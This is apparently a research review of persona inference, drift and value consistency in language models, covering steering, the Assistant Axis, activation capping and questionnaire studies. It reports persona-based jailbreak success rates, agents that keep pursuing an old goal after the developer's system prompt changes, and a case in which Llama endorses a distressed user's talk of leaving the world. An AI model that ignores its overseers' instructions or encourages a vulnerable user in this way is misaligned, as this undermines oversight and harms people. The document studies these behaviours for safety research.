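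A command should produce only the requested behavior, whereas a description of a person may also bring out traits it doesn't mention. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this with models fine-tuned on stories about a helpful type of character and a rival type, such as a sarcastic one. Each type had a tracer, a distinctive habit that showed whose traits a model had picked up. When a system prompt elicited a persona like the rival, the rival's tracer appeared too. In another version, the rival was sarcastic, used lists and ended replies in French. The more of this style the model's persona had, the more often the rival's tracer appeared and the less often the helpful character's did.

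Instruction-following alone doesn't explain why a model would add a habit that nobody requested. The model may have learned only that the tracer goes with sarcastic writing, without representing a person who has both traits. Still, the result shows that a system prompt, like the biographical facts about Hitler, can bring in traits that the text never mentions.

### Steering during training

Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to stop a model from acquiring a trait. Normally, fine-tuning on flattering answers changes the weights until the model flatters by default. In preventative steering, researchers add the flattery vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The vector already produces flattery, so training changes the weights less. Under the hypothesis, the vector accounts for the flattering data, so the model can predict that data without a more flattering default character.

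Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the method independently on three models. Fine-tuning on flattering or hallucinated answers raised the trait scores from between 4 and 34% to between 89 and 100%. Preventative steering reduced them only partly, even at the strongest setting, but coherence and general knowledge hardly changed. The researchers also measured how often harmful requests from a standard set of attacks succeeded:

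| Model | Trait in the training data | Trait score, strongest steering | Successful attacks, no steering | Successful attacks, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
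| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector affected the refusal of harmful requests far more than it affected hallucination. Most of the fall in successful attacks came at low steering strengths, where the models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time. A vector for one trait evidently carries information about others, so we shouldn't treat persona vectors as independent of one another.

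The high attack rates without steering also suggest that training on invented facts weakened refusals in general, as it would if the models had inferred a careless character from the data. The sycophancy data had a much smaller effect. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, and a second test of unsafe requests showed a smaller improvement in the Qwen models, so the exact figures are uncertain. *VSPO* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, using steering to vary the model's behaviour during training.

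### Do instructions and demonstrations use the same parts of a model?

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues made the most direct comparison of instructions with examples, though they studied tasks rather than traits. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), they extended the function vectors of Todd and colleagues to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They used the same method, but replaced the scrambled examples with uninformative text of similar length. For about 50 simple tasks, they compared the 20 attention heads that contributed most when the prompt gave instructions with the 20 that contributed most when it gave examples.

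The two sets shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and only four in Llama 3.1 8B. That overlap is small but well above chance, because two random sets of 20 from Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 attention heads would share 0.4 heads on average.

Function vectors from instructions and from demonstrations also had only partly overlapping effects. With no prompt, vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They did badly when the prompt contained examples with scrambled answers, while vectors from demonstrations worked well there. Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding either one alone. Some of this gain came from the stronger intervention, since adding the same vector twice sometimes helped as much.

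Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using one kind of prompt to choose the attention heads and the other to supply their activations. Heads chosen for instructions still carried useful information when the model read demonstrations, but the reverse worked less well. Instructions seem to depend on additional mechanisms that develop mainly in post-training. In the OLMo 2 family, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, while vectors from demonstrations already worked in the base model.

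None of this rules out a single variable for character, because two sets of attention heads could deliver information to the same place. Among the heads that instructions and demonstrations shared, activations were more alike in later layers, as they would be if the two routes converged. Davidson and colleagues point out that they can't prove there is no common representation, only that their method didn't find one. Still, with only partial overlap, a monitor built from contrasting system prompts, as persona vectors are, could miss the same trait when examples produce it.

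"Variable" probably has to mean a set of numbers. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) computed directions for 385 traits in Qwen2.5 7B. The strongest dimension accounted for 36.6% of the variation among them. The similarities between traits had a correlation of 0.76 with those in human data, and removing that dimension lowered the correlation to 0.61. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) similarly uses contrasting system prompts to map a space of 240 traits. A prompt and a set of examples could therefore set the same value for a character's warmth but different values for its honesty.

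### When the prompt and the conversation disagree

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested a case very close to the example of the formal prompt and the casual turns. They gave 13 models an instruction, followed by one to 50 prewritten assistant turns that did something else. Some instructions required a fixed phrase. Others set a task, such as translating into Russian, or a persona, such as a casual speaker who uses emoji when the prewritten turns were in the voice of a formal academic. The instruction was in the first user message, and the system prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant", so the experiment tested instructions in general, not a developer's authority.

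Every model, in at least some conditions, followed its instruction much less often as contrary turns accumulated. With tasks and personas, average compliance first fell to half or below after 43 contrary turns in GPT-5.2, 22 in Claude Opus 4.6 and one in Hermes 4 70B. The evidence reading predicts this decline, whereas a model that treated the instruction purely as a command would not behave this way.

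The model's prior from training seems to matter as well. Despite contrary turns, models told always to answer "I love being helpful" did so 32% of the time, compared with 18% for "I hate being helpful". Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions over contrary turns 87% of the time when the instructions agreed with its training, for example by asking for true statements rather than false ones, but only 6% of the time when they conflicted with it. If the instruction and the model's trained character both add to the log odds, overcoming them together should take more contrary turns.

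But another result favours copying as the explanation. Models gave in fastest when the earlier turns repeated a fixed phrase, and more slowly when those turns were varied paragraphs. A further test suggested that the difference came from the variety of the text, not from whether the answer had to engage with the question. If the models were mainly inferring who was speaking, the varied replies should have had at least as much influence as the repeated phrase, because a dozen different replies in an academic's voice surely reveal more about a character than one phrase repeated a dozen times.

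A model might also drift because a long conversation makes it lose track of the instruction at the start. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report* on agents that a system prompt had told to pursue a goal in a simulated stock market. Replacing the middle of the run with one long, meaningless message caused little drift from the goal. Replacing the agent's own replies with repeated random sentences caused more, which again suggests that models drift because they continue patterns.

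Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested newer models in the same market. The system prompt told each agent to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to care about the environment. All the newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3 235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini went back to the goal in the system prompt.

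In a further test, the researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps to demand lower emissions instead of profit, but left the agent's earlier actions in the context. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did too when it could reason first. The standard version of Sonnet consistently kept pursuing profit, as did Qwen3 235B, whose 15 steps of earlier behaviour outweighed the developer's new instruction.

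Results from Menon and colleagues suggest that giving the system prompt priority over the user and resisting the influence of past behaviour are separate abilities. They asked the agents for profit in the system prompt and for lower emissions in the user message. The two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3 235B followed it next most often, although it was among the quickest to inherit drift. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, yet they had switched goals immediately when the system prompt changed. These results are about goals in one simulation. In a second one, set in a hospital, most agents that took over from a drifted model returned to the goal more easily.

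Adding examples that agree with the prompt doesn't always help. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, compared system prompts that gave a role ("You are a safe AI assistant") with ones that set a task ("Generate safe responses"). A few example exchanges raised the rate of safe answers by an average of 2.0% with role prompts and lowered it by 6.6% with task prompts. Examples of safe behaviour should make a safe character more likely under either prompt, so simple addition in log odds can't explain the drop. The gain with role prompts fits the hypothesis but is small.

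Instructions can also conflict with each other. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposed personas with equal authority. The models identified the conflict when asked about it, but when doing tasks they often favoured one persona without mentioning the other.

Behaviour under a system prompt may therefore reveal little about what a model has inferred. In *System prompts vs partner adaptation in LLMs*, a small qualitative study, the system prompt made DeepSeek V4 Pro a cheerful helper for young children, but the user talked about pensions and maternity leave. In its written reasoning, the model identified the user as an adult, then added that "we're to use very simple words", and its reply still explained the family's finances in terms a child would understand. A researcher who saw only the reply would have concluded that the model hadn't noticed it was talking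 to an adult. In another conversation, the prompt described the user as an expert cardiologist, and the model stopped responding in the prescribed manner when the user's questions didn't fit that description. Both inferences were about the user, not the model's own character.

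## Does character drift during a conversation, or is it inferred afresh at each turn?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the misleading turns. In an ordinary conversation, the model writes its own side, and its character can still change without anyone trying to change it. Researchers call this persona drift.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured drift by having two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French", paired with a test question and a short program to check the answer. To test a given round, the researchers went back to that point in the finished conversation and replaced the partner's message with the test question, so the tests didn't affect the conversation. Across 200 conversations, the model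 gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model was attending less to its prompt. When a transformer writes a token, each attention head divides its attention among all the earlier tokens, in shares that add up to one. In one head of a smaller Llama 2 model, the system prompt's share stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They tried increasing the share by raising it to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5, for example, turns a share of 4% into 20%. The model then followed its prompt for longer, but did worse on a test of general knowledge.

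The paper presents fading attention only as a hypothesis, because the evidence is that the two declines happened together. Fading attention would explain why the model stopped following its own prompt, but not why it took up its partner's instructions. It had never seen those instructions, so it must have inferred or copied them from the partner's messages.

### What can carry over from one turn to the next?

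An ordinary chatbot has no memory of a conversation apart from the text in its context. (Software usually stores the activations for earlier tokens to save time, but the model could recompute them from the text.) In one sense, then, a model always infers its character afresh. The open question is how much the earlier turns count. Let x be the model's distance from its default character. The two extremes are

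gradual drift: x now = x at the previous turn + a push from the latest message

repeated inference: x now = the distance that the latest message calls for

Suppose a user talks about grief for ten turns and then asks for help with a spreadsheet. A model whose character drifts would answer in the character it had reached by then, while one that infers its character from the latest message would return to its default at once.

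The simplest form of the Bayesian hypothesis predicts something closer to gradual drift, because every turn adds to the log odds. If the latest message largely determines a model's character, either the model heavily discounts older evidence or it mostly infers which character fits the current message.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for drift away from the default Assistant in *The Assistant Axis*, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They first needed a way to measure a model's distance from its default:

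1. They drew up a list of 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions in every role, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
3. Another model discarded the answers that weren't in character, and separated full role-play from cases where the model still identified as an AI.
4. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers, much as one does for a persona vector. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model, because some roles produced both a full and a partial version.
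5. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles, although each vector contains thousands of numbers. The most important direction was almost the same in all three models. Characters such as the bard and the ghost were at one end, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant were at the other. The default Assistant was very close to the consultant's end, but nearer the middle on the other directions.

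The Assistant Axis itself comes from a simpler calculation:

Assistant Axis = average activation of the default Assistant − average of all the fully played roles

In the middle layer, the axis points in much the same direction as the first principal component (cosine similarity above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction). A model's position on the axis is a single number that is high when the model is close to its default.

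Steering along the axis changes behaviour. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the Assistant and told it to act as a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Strong steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering base models towards the Assistant produced more speakers who described themselves as therapists or consultants and fewer who described a religious purpose. This suggests that post-training built the Assistant partly from helpful human characters in the training text.

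However, one number can't describe a whole character. All the persona directions together accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction as a measuring scale, not as the unique direction of the Assistant.

### Which conversations move a model?

Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns and no system prompt. They repeated this for each of the three models and with three simulated users (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5).

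The models stayed near their default in coding and writing conversations. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three moved well away from it, whichever AI played the user. The models tended to be near the Assistant when users asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits. They tended to be further away when users disclosed emotions, demanded that the model describe its experiences, or asked for a particular author's voice.

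The researchers then tested how well the latest user message predicted the model's position. They converted about 15,000 messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and fitted a linear regression. The embeddings predicted the position of the next reply with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but predicted the change from the previous reply with an R² of only 0.10. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends most strongly on the latest message, not on its previous position.

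This would be expected if the model inferred its character afresh at each turn. Each message would indicate a particular character, so it should predict the model's new position, and the size of the change would also depend on the previous position. If each message instead shifted the model from its previous position, the message should predict the change itself.

But gradual drift can produce the same two numbers. For example, a model might move exactly one unit away from its default at every turn of a therapy conversation, for 15 turns, and never move in a coding conversation. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and a message shows only which kind of conversation it belongs to, then with equal numbers of both kinds, the message explains 55% of the variation in position but only 3% of the variation in the change. The two kinds of conversation differ by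 an average of eight units in position but by only one unit in each change, and measurement error can easily hide a difference that small.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each user message also depends on the conversation before it. A message like "You're the only one who understands me" usually comes after many others, so it carries information about the history as well as its own content. A regression on natural conversations can't separate the two.

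In a more informative case study, they told Qwen to play a broker of insider-trading tips, and its position fell far from the Assistant. Later, the user asked several ordinary questions about doing research as a hobby investor, and the position returned to the normal range. Qwen then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests. The role instruction was still in the context, so the more recent messages had partly overridden it. The other half of the runs suggest that the instruction still had some effect.

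### Changing the history but keeping the question

A better test would hold the latest message fixed and change what came before it. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, did this for three kinds of behaviour: refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. They first ran conversations made of similar questions and counted how often a behaviour continued from one turn to the next. Their measure of persistence is a sum:

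P(behaviour now | behaviour at the last turn) + P(no behaviour now | no behaviour at the last turn)

On one set of harmful requests, three open models refused 90% of the time when their last turn was a refusal and 33% of the time when it was an answer, a difference of 57 percentage points. The effect was smaller for hallucination, which was only about 12 points more likely after a turn that contained one than after a turn that didn't.

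Neighbouring questions were similar, though, so a model might refuse twice in a row just because both requests were equally dangerous. When the researchers kept the question the same and varied only the model's previous behaviour, the sums for Llama 3.1 8B were between 1.03 and 1.20. For the two sets of refusal questions, they were 1.17 and 1.05, whereas the earlier averages across the three models were 1.57 and 1.59. Some persistence remained, but much of the original effect probably came from the questions. The last turn also mattered more than the two before it, as it would if the models gave less weight to older evidence.

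Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, give more direct evidence that a model's state can change quickly. They trained a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones using Gemma 3 27B's activations. They included training conversations in which the model had to give the opposite answer to every question, so that the classifier wouldn't just detect which answer the model was supposed to give. They then had Gemma read a conversation in which a chatbot described the power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero, and its activations represented the false answers as true. Its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

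In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, Gemma's activations represented the claim that they were conscious as true when Gemma played one side and as false when it played the other. A slowly drifting state couldn't produce this, because the two sides shared one context and were only a message apart. The model must have used the current speaker to decide which view to represent.

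Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as role-play. Gemma had not taken part in the chakra conversation, but reading a transcript of it was enough to produce the change, while science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect. These results concern factual claims and come from a small number of conversations, so they don't show that every trait can change as quickly. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering in the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The Assistant Axis might have the same problem, since Lu and colleagues computed it from answers to single questions.

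Neither study measures how much a model's own earlier replies contribute to drift in its character. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a suitable method in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* to study task performance. They replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged". Across 2,973 conversations, this raised final-answer scores by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the effect was large in some conversations. Among conversations in which the model had done worse than with a single complete prompt, 64% contained at least one reply whose removal improved the result. Replaying the therapy conversations of Lu and colleagues this way would show whether the model was reacting to the user's distress or to its own increasingly intimate replies.

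### How repeated inference can produce gradual drift

A conversation can drift even if the model keeps nothing from earlier turns. Suppose two copies of a model talk to each other, and the warmth of each reply is 1 plus 0.8 times the warmth of the message it answers. If the opening message has a warmth of 0, warmth rises to 1, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0 over the next four replies before levelling off near 5. Each reply depends only on the message before it, but warmth builds gradually because each reply is evidence for the next.

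Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, report that drift does tend to level off. They gave several small and mid-sized models a goal and measured how far their next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1 in the same conversation. They then fitted a line to the changes:

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, balancing at −a ÷ b. For Llama 3.1 8B, reminders of the goal lowered this balance from 20.4 to 17.6. Dongre and colleagues describe the negative slope as a restoring force. However, b would also be negative if each turn's divergence were an independent draw around a fixed average, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. Independent draws would give a b of about −1, whereas a slow return to the balance would give a value just below zero,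 so the size of b is more informative than its sign. The conversations were also short, lasting about ten turns at most.

Longer conversations between models often end in a characteristic way, which researchers call an attractor state. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against copies of themselves and against one another. When a model debated itself, the embeddings of its replies moved towards a region that depended more on the model than on the topic.

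Their separation score exaggerates how distinct these regions are. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final replies. They take any value above 1 as a sign of separation, but the distance between points in two clusters includes the spread of both clusters, so the score can never fall below 1. Two completely overlapping clusters with equal spread would score 2. Four of the eight models (which include Claude Opus 4.5, though it had only shorter debates with itself) scored between 1.5 and 1.84. Better evidence comes from repeated runs, which ended in similar regions, and from conversations without assigned sides, which showed the same pattern.

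When different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Claude Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation itself also spread to its partners. Each model therefore seems to combine a stable tendency of its own with evidence from its partner, as we would expect if it had a prior of some strength, although copying the partner's style would produce much the same results.

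The best-known attractor is the "spiritual bliss" state, which Anthropic first reported in conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4. The copies moved from philosophy to gratitude and then to increasingly abstract spiritual language. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested seven models from several developers. Two copies of each model exchanged 60 messages, starting from "Hello!" with no task, in five separate runs, and another model judged which state each conversation had reached. Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the spiritual bliss state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

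Mutual reinforcement, as in the warmth example, could explain why a conversation moves in one direction and stays there, but not why four models from different developers all end up on spirituality, or why Claude Haiku differs from Claude Sonnet.

### Drift in long coding sessions

Models stayed near their default when coding in Lu and colleagues' 15-turn conversations, but real programming sessions can last thousands of steps. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from volunteers. They copied each session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3, where 3 was typical of an AI assistant. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length.

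They tested 23 models on one coding session of 9,643 steps. In 17 of them, the session lowered the score by at least 0.3 points compared with a control of meaningless text. For instance, a model would say it had no preferences after the meaningless text but would choose Python after the coding session. In a later test in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 changed the most, by 1.2 points, while GPT-6 hardly changed and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

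Across all 57 sessions, the change was present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and became slightly smaller later. Shuffled sessions and sessions about unrelated work produced similar changes. The change also remained after compaction, in which software replaces a long history with a summary. These results fit inference from the kind of context better than gradual drift. The model may infer that it is in the middle of a working session with a programmer, where a direct answer is more natural than a disclaimer.

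Whether this counts as a change of character is debatable. The model still gave typical assistant answers to questions about its identity, so the change was mainly in tone and in willingness to express preferences. Judges from five model families disagreed about how large the change was, and even about its average direction, although measures that didn't use a judge also showed a change in style. Also, most of the models in the 23-model comparison were reading a session that Claude had produced, not one of their own.

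A reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back to typical assistant answers. However, the reminder told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences, and several of the questions asked about preferences, so the result is less impressive than it seems. Ding and colleagues describe the reminder as a general reset of style rather than a specific cure for drift. The result still shows that a recent instruction can outweigh the rest of the session, even after thousands of steps.

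### Does leaving the Assistant make a model harmful?

Lu and colleagues asked whether distance from the Assistant predicts harmful behaviour. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 first turns, then followed each one with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model answered the harmful requests (correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). Models near the Assistant end rarely gave harmful answers.

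A correlation of that size means position accounts for only 15 to 27% of the variation. The role matters too. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The role instruction also remained in the context during the second turn, so it could have caused both the distance and the harm. The experiment shows that position on the axis is a useful warning sign of harmful answers, but not that a model carries harmfulness over from one reply to the next.

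The spiritual bliss conversations show that greater distance does not always lead to more harm. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models harmful scientific requests after these long conversations, and the share of safe answers rose in every model that had room to improve. Among the models that had reached the bliss state, Claude Sonnet's answers were already almost always safe, and the other three showed the largest increases of any models. The spiritual content may not have been the cause, since a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer.

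If leaving the Assistant does cause some of the harm, keeping the model near it should help. Lu and colleagues do this with activation capping, which changes the activations only when they fall too far along the axis:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis, h·v is the model's position on it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v is (1, 0) and τ is 3. An activation of (5, 4) has a position of 5, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. An activation of (1, 4) has a position of 1, so the minimum is 1 − 3 = −2, and subtracting −2 × (1, 0) moves the activation to (3, 4). The second number, which could represent the subject of the conversation, stays at 4. Ordinary steering would have moved both activations.

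The researchers set τ close to the default Assistant's average position and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts designed to obtain harmful answers by giving the model a persona. These attacks worked 65 to 89% of the time without capping. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, so roughly three in ten attacks would still succeed. It caused no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, though other settings did. The researchers chose this setting because it did best on these same tests, so we should expect it to do somewhat worse on new ones.

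They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong without an attack. In one, a simulated user became attached to Llama, stopped wanting to talk to anyone else and finally spoke of leaving the world behind. Llama endorsed this. With capping and the same user messages, it recognized the signs of distress and encouraged the user to seek contact with other people. But capping had also changed Llama's earlier replies, so the comparison doesn't show whether capping was needed throughout the conversation. Applying the cap only to the last reply would help separate the effect of the current message from that of the model's earlier replies.

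## Do a model's values stay the same from one context to another?

A model can drift during one conversation and still begin the next with its usual values. If a model infers its character from the prompt, its values should change when the prompt points to a different sort of speaker, and otherwise stay the same. Researchers have tested four kinds of consistency:

- Across rewordings: they ask the same question in other words, formats or languages and count how often the answer changes.
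- Across topics and conversations: they ask related questions, or give the same questionnaire after conversations about different things.
- Across assigned personas: they tell the model to play various characters and check which values change with the character.
- Between words and actions: they compare what a model says about itself with what it does in a task.

A change in behaviour doesn't always mean a change in values. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) treats behaviour as a sum:

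behaviour = stable level + response to the situation + noise

In people, the last two terms are large. The paper cites an analysis of Reddit posts in which 72 to 74% of the variance in 26 traits was within individuals, although some of that was measurement noise. Rewording should change only the noise, but a new situation can reasonably change the response.

### Scores and rankings

Suppose a model rates the importance of four values from 1 to 6 after three different conversations:

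| Conversation beforehand | Honesty | Kindness | Tradition | Power | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| A joke | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Chess | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |

After the joke, every score is a point higher, but the ranking is the same as after grammar. The model may just be using the scale more generously. After chess, the average is back to 3.5, but tradition and power now rank above honesty and kindness. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is 1 between grammar and the joke and −0.6 between grammar and chess. Someone who compared only the averages would see a change after the joke but miss the change in the model's priorities after chess.

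Psychologists use "ipsative stability" to mean how stable one individual's ranking of values is. Rank-order stability is how stable the ranking of a group's members is on a single value, for instance whether Gandalf always scores higher on benevolence than Sauron. A model that answered the questionnaire the same way whichever character it played would have perfect ipsative stability but no rank-order stability.

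### Early tests with questionnaires

The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers, none of them neutral. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave it to ten models in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. When the prompt didn't require a choice, four of the models never made one, and the other six failed to choose at least about a quarter of the time. Most earlier researchers had therefore ordered the model to pick an option. In their most forceful version of this order, Röttger and colleagues added that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't choose.

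They then varied the wording for two models that usually followed such orders. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when prompted for its "thoughts", but disagreed when prompted for its "view". Rewording the prompt reversed its answers in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B's on 14. For each model, the two most distant results were further apart than the test's placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, although every result was in the same left-wing, libertarian quarter of the chart.

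In a third test, the models wrote something like a blog post about each proposition instead of choosing an option. On about a third of the propositions, they switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing, and they never switched the other way. A model that moved between political characters should have switched in both directions, so a tendency to agree with multiple-choice statements may explain much of the change. Röttger and colleagues place the models somewhere between a single stable persona and a mixture of many, because some answers never changed and others seemed to depend on chance differences in wording.

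Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found more consistency in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*. They used 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, with paraphrases, open-ended versions and translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They measured inconsistency by how much a model's answer probabilities changed from one version to another. A score of 0 means no change, and about 0.46 means a complete reversal between two options. Across related questions on one topic, human participants averaged 0.29 and Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19. Llama 3 scored 0 on women's rights but about 0.4 on euthanasia, and people's scores were similarly uneven. Some inconsistency is reasonable, since a person can oppose euthanasia morally and still want it to be legal.

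This comparison favours the models because it treats a person's answer as a definite yes or no, but a model's answer as a probability. A model that moves from 55% "yes" to 45% has hardly changed, but a person who is equally torn may reverse their answer and get the worst possible score. A model that always gives both answers 50% also counts as perfectly consistent, which might be why the base version of Llama 3 scored 0.12, better than the post-trained one.

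### The same questionnaire after different conversations

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) measured how stable a model's ranking of values is across conversations. A model can't score well on this measure, called ipsative stability, by being undecided. Each of 21 models exchanged three messages with a copy of itself about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess, then filled in a standard questionnaire about ten values, including security and benevolence. With no assigned persona, Mixtral 8x7B had the highest stability, at 0.84, while the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 0.47. Every post-trained model had a more stable ranking than its base version, the opposite of what Moore and colleagues found with probabilities. Both results make sense if base models have no strong preferences, because small shifts between nearly tied values can change their order.

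The figure for people followed from age 20 to 28 was 0.59. Kovač and colleagues point out that this comparison favors the models, because the people had eight years in which to change and the models had only a conversation about chess.

The models' values were less stable when they were assigned personas. When Mixtral played 60 of Tolkien's characters, its rank-order stability was 0.43, compared with 0.66 for the people in their twenties. As the conversations grew from 3 to 43 messages, rank-order stability fell to about 0.15, while ipsative stability stayed the same. The characters had all moved towards a similar set of values, without becoming erratic. One would expect this if a persona instruction is only a piece of evidence, since dozens of helpful messages about grammar are evidence for the Assistant and against Sauron. But the result would be the same if the model had fixed values and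 gradually stopped playing the characters.

Some values stay the same when a model is given a different persona. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, gave models many random personas and found that the models' answers stayed skewed in the same direction on certain values, especially harm avoidance and fairness.

Later studies give different impressions of how much an assigned persona matters, but their figures are compatible, because a factor's share of the variance depends on what the researchers chose to vary. *Stable Personas* (2026) compared personas of low, moderate and high intensity. Differences between repeated conversations under identical conditions accounted for only about 7% of the variance, both in the models' descriptions of themselves and in observers' ratings. By this measure, personas look very stable. *Measure what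 Matters* (2025) varied the situation, asking models how they would act in different scenarios. The scenario accounted for 39% of the variance and the persona for 3.7%. A situation can affect behavior much more than personality does, as when brave and timid people alike leave a burning building.

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) found that personality scores remained unstable even in larger models. Scores varied significantly more for misaligned personas than for the helpful assistant. A strong prior in favour of the Assistant could explain the difference, because it would reinforce a helpful persona and work against a misaligned one.

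### Do models have coherent preferences?

In 2025, two groups reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether models have values at all. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, so that a habit of picking option A would cancel out. They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers for how much a model values each outcome, that would predict its choices:

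P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility from one choice to the next, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns the result into a probability. If the average is 1 for x and 0 for the other outcome, and both variances are 0.5, the model should prefer x about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". If a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak, its preferences form a cycle that no set of utilities can fit. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed cycles, compared with the quarter expected if a model chose at random. Utilities also predicted the choices of more capable models better than those of less capable ones. In GPT-4o and its smaller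 version, the utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, across different wordings, and between questions asked alone and questions placed after long programming logs.

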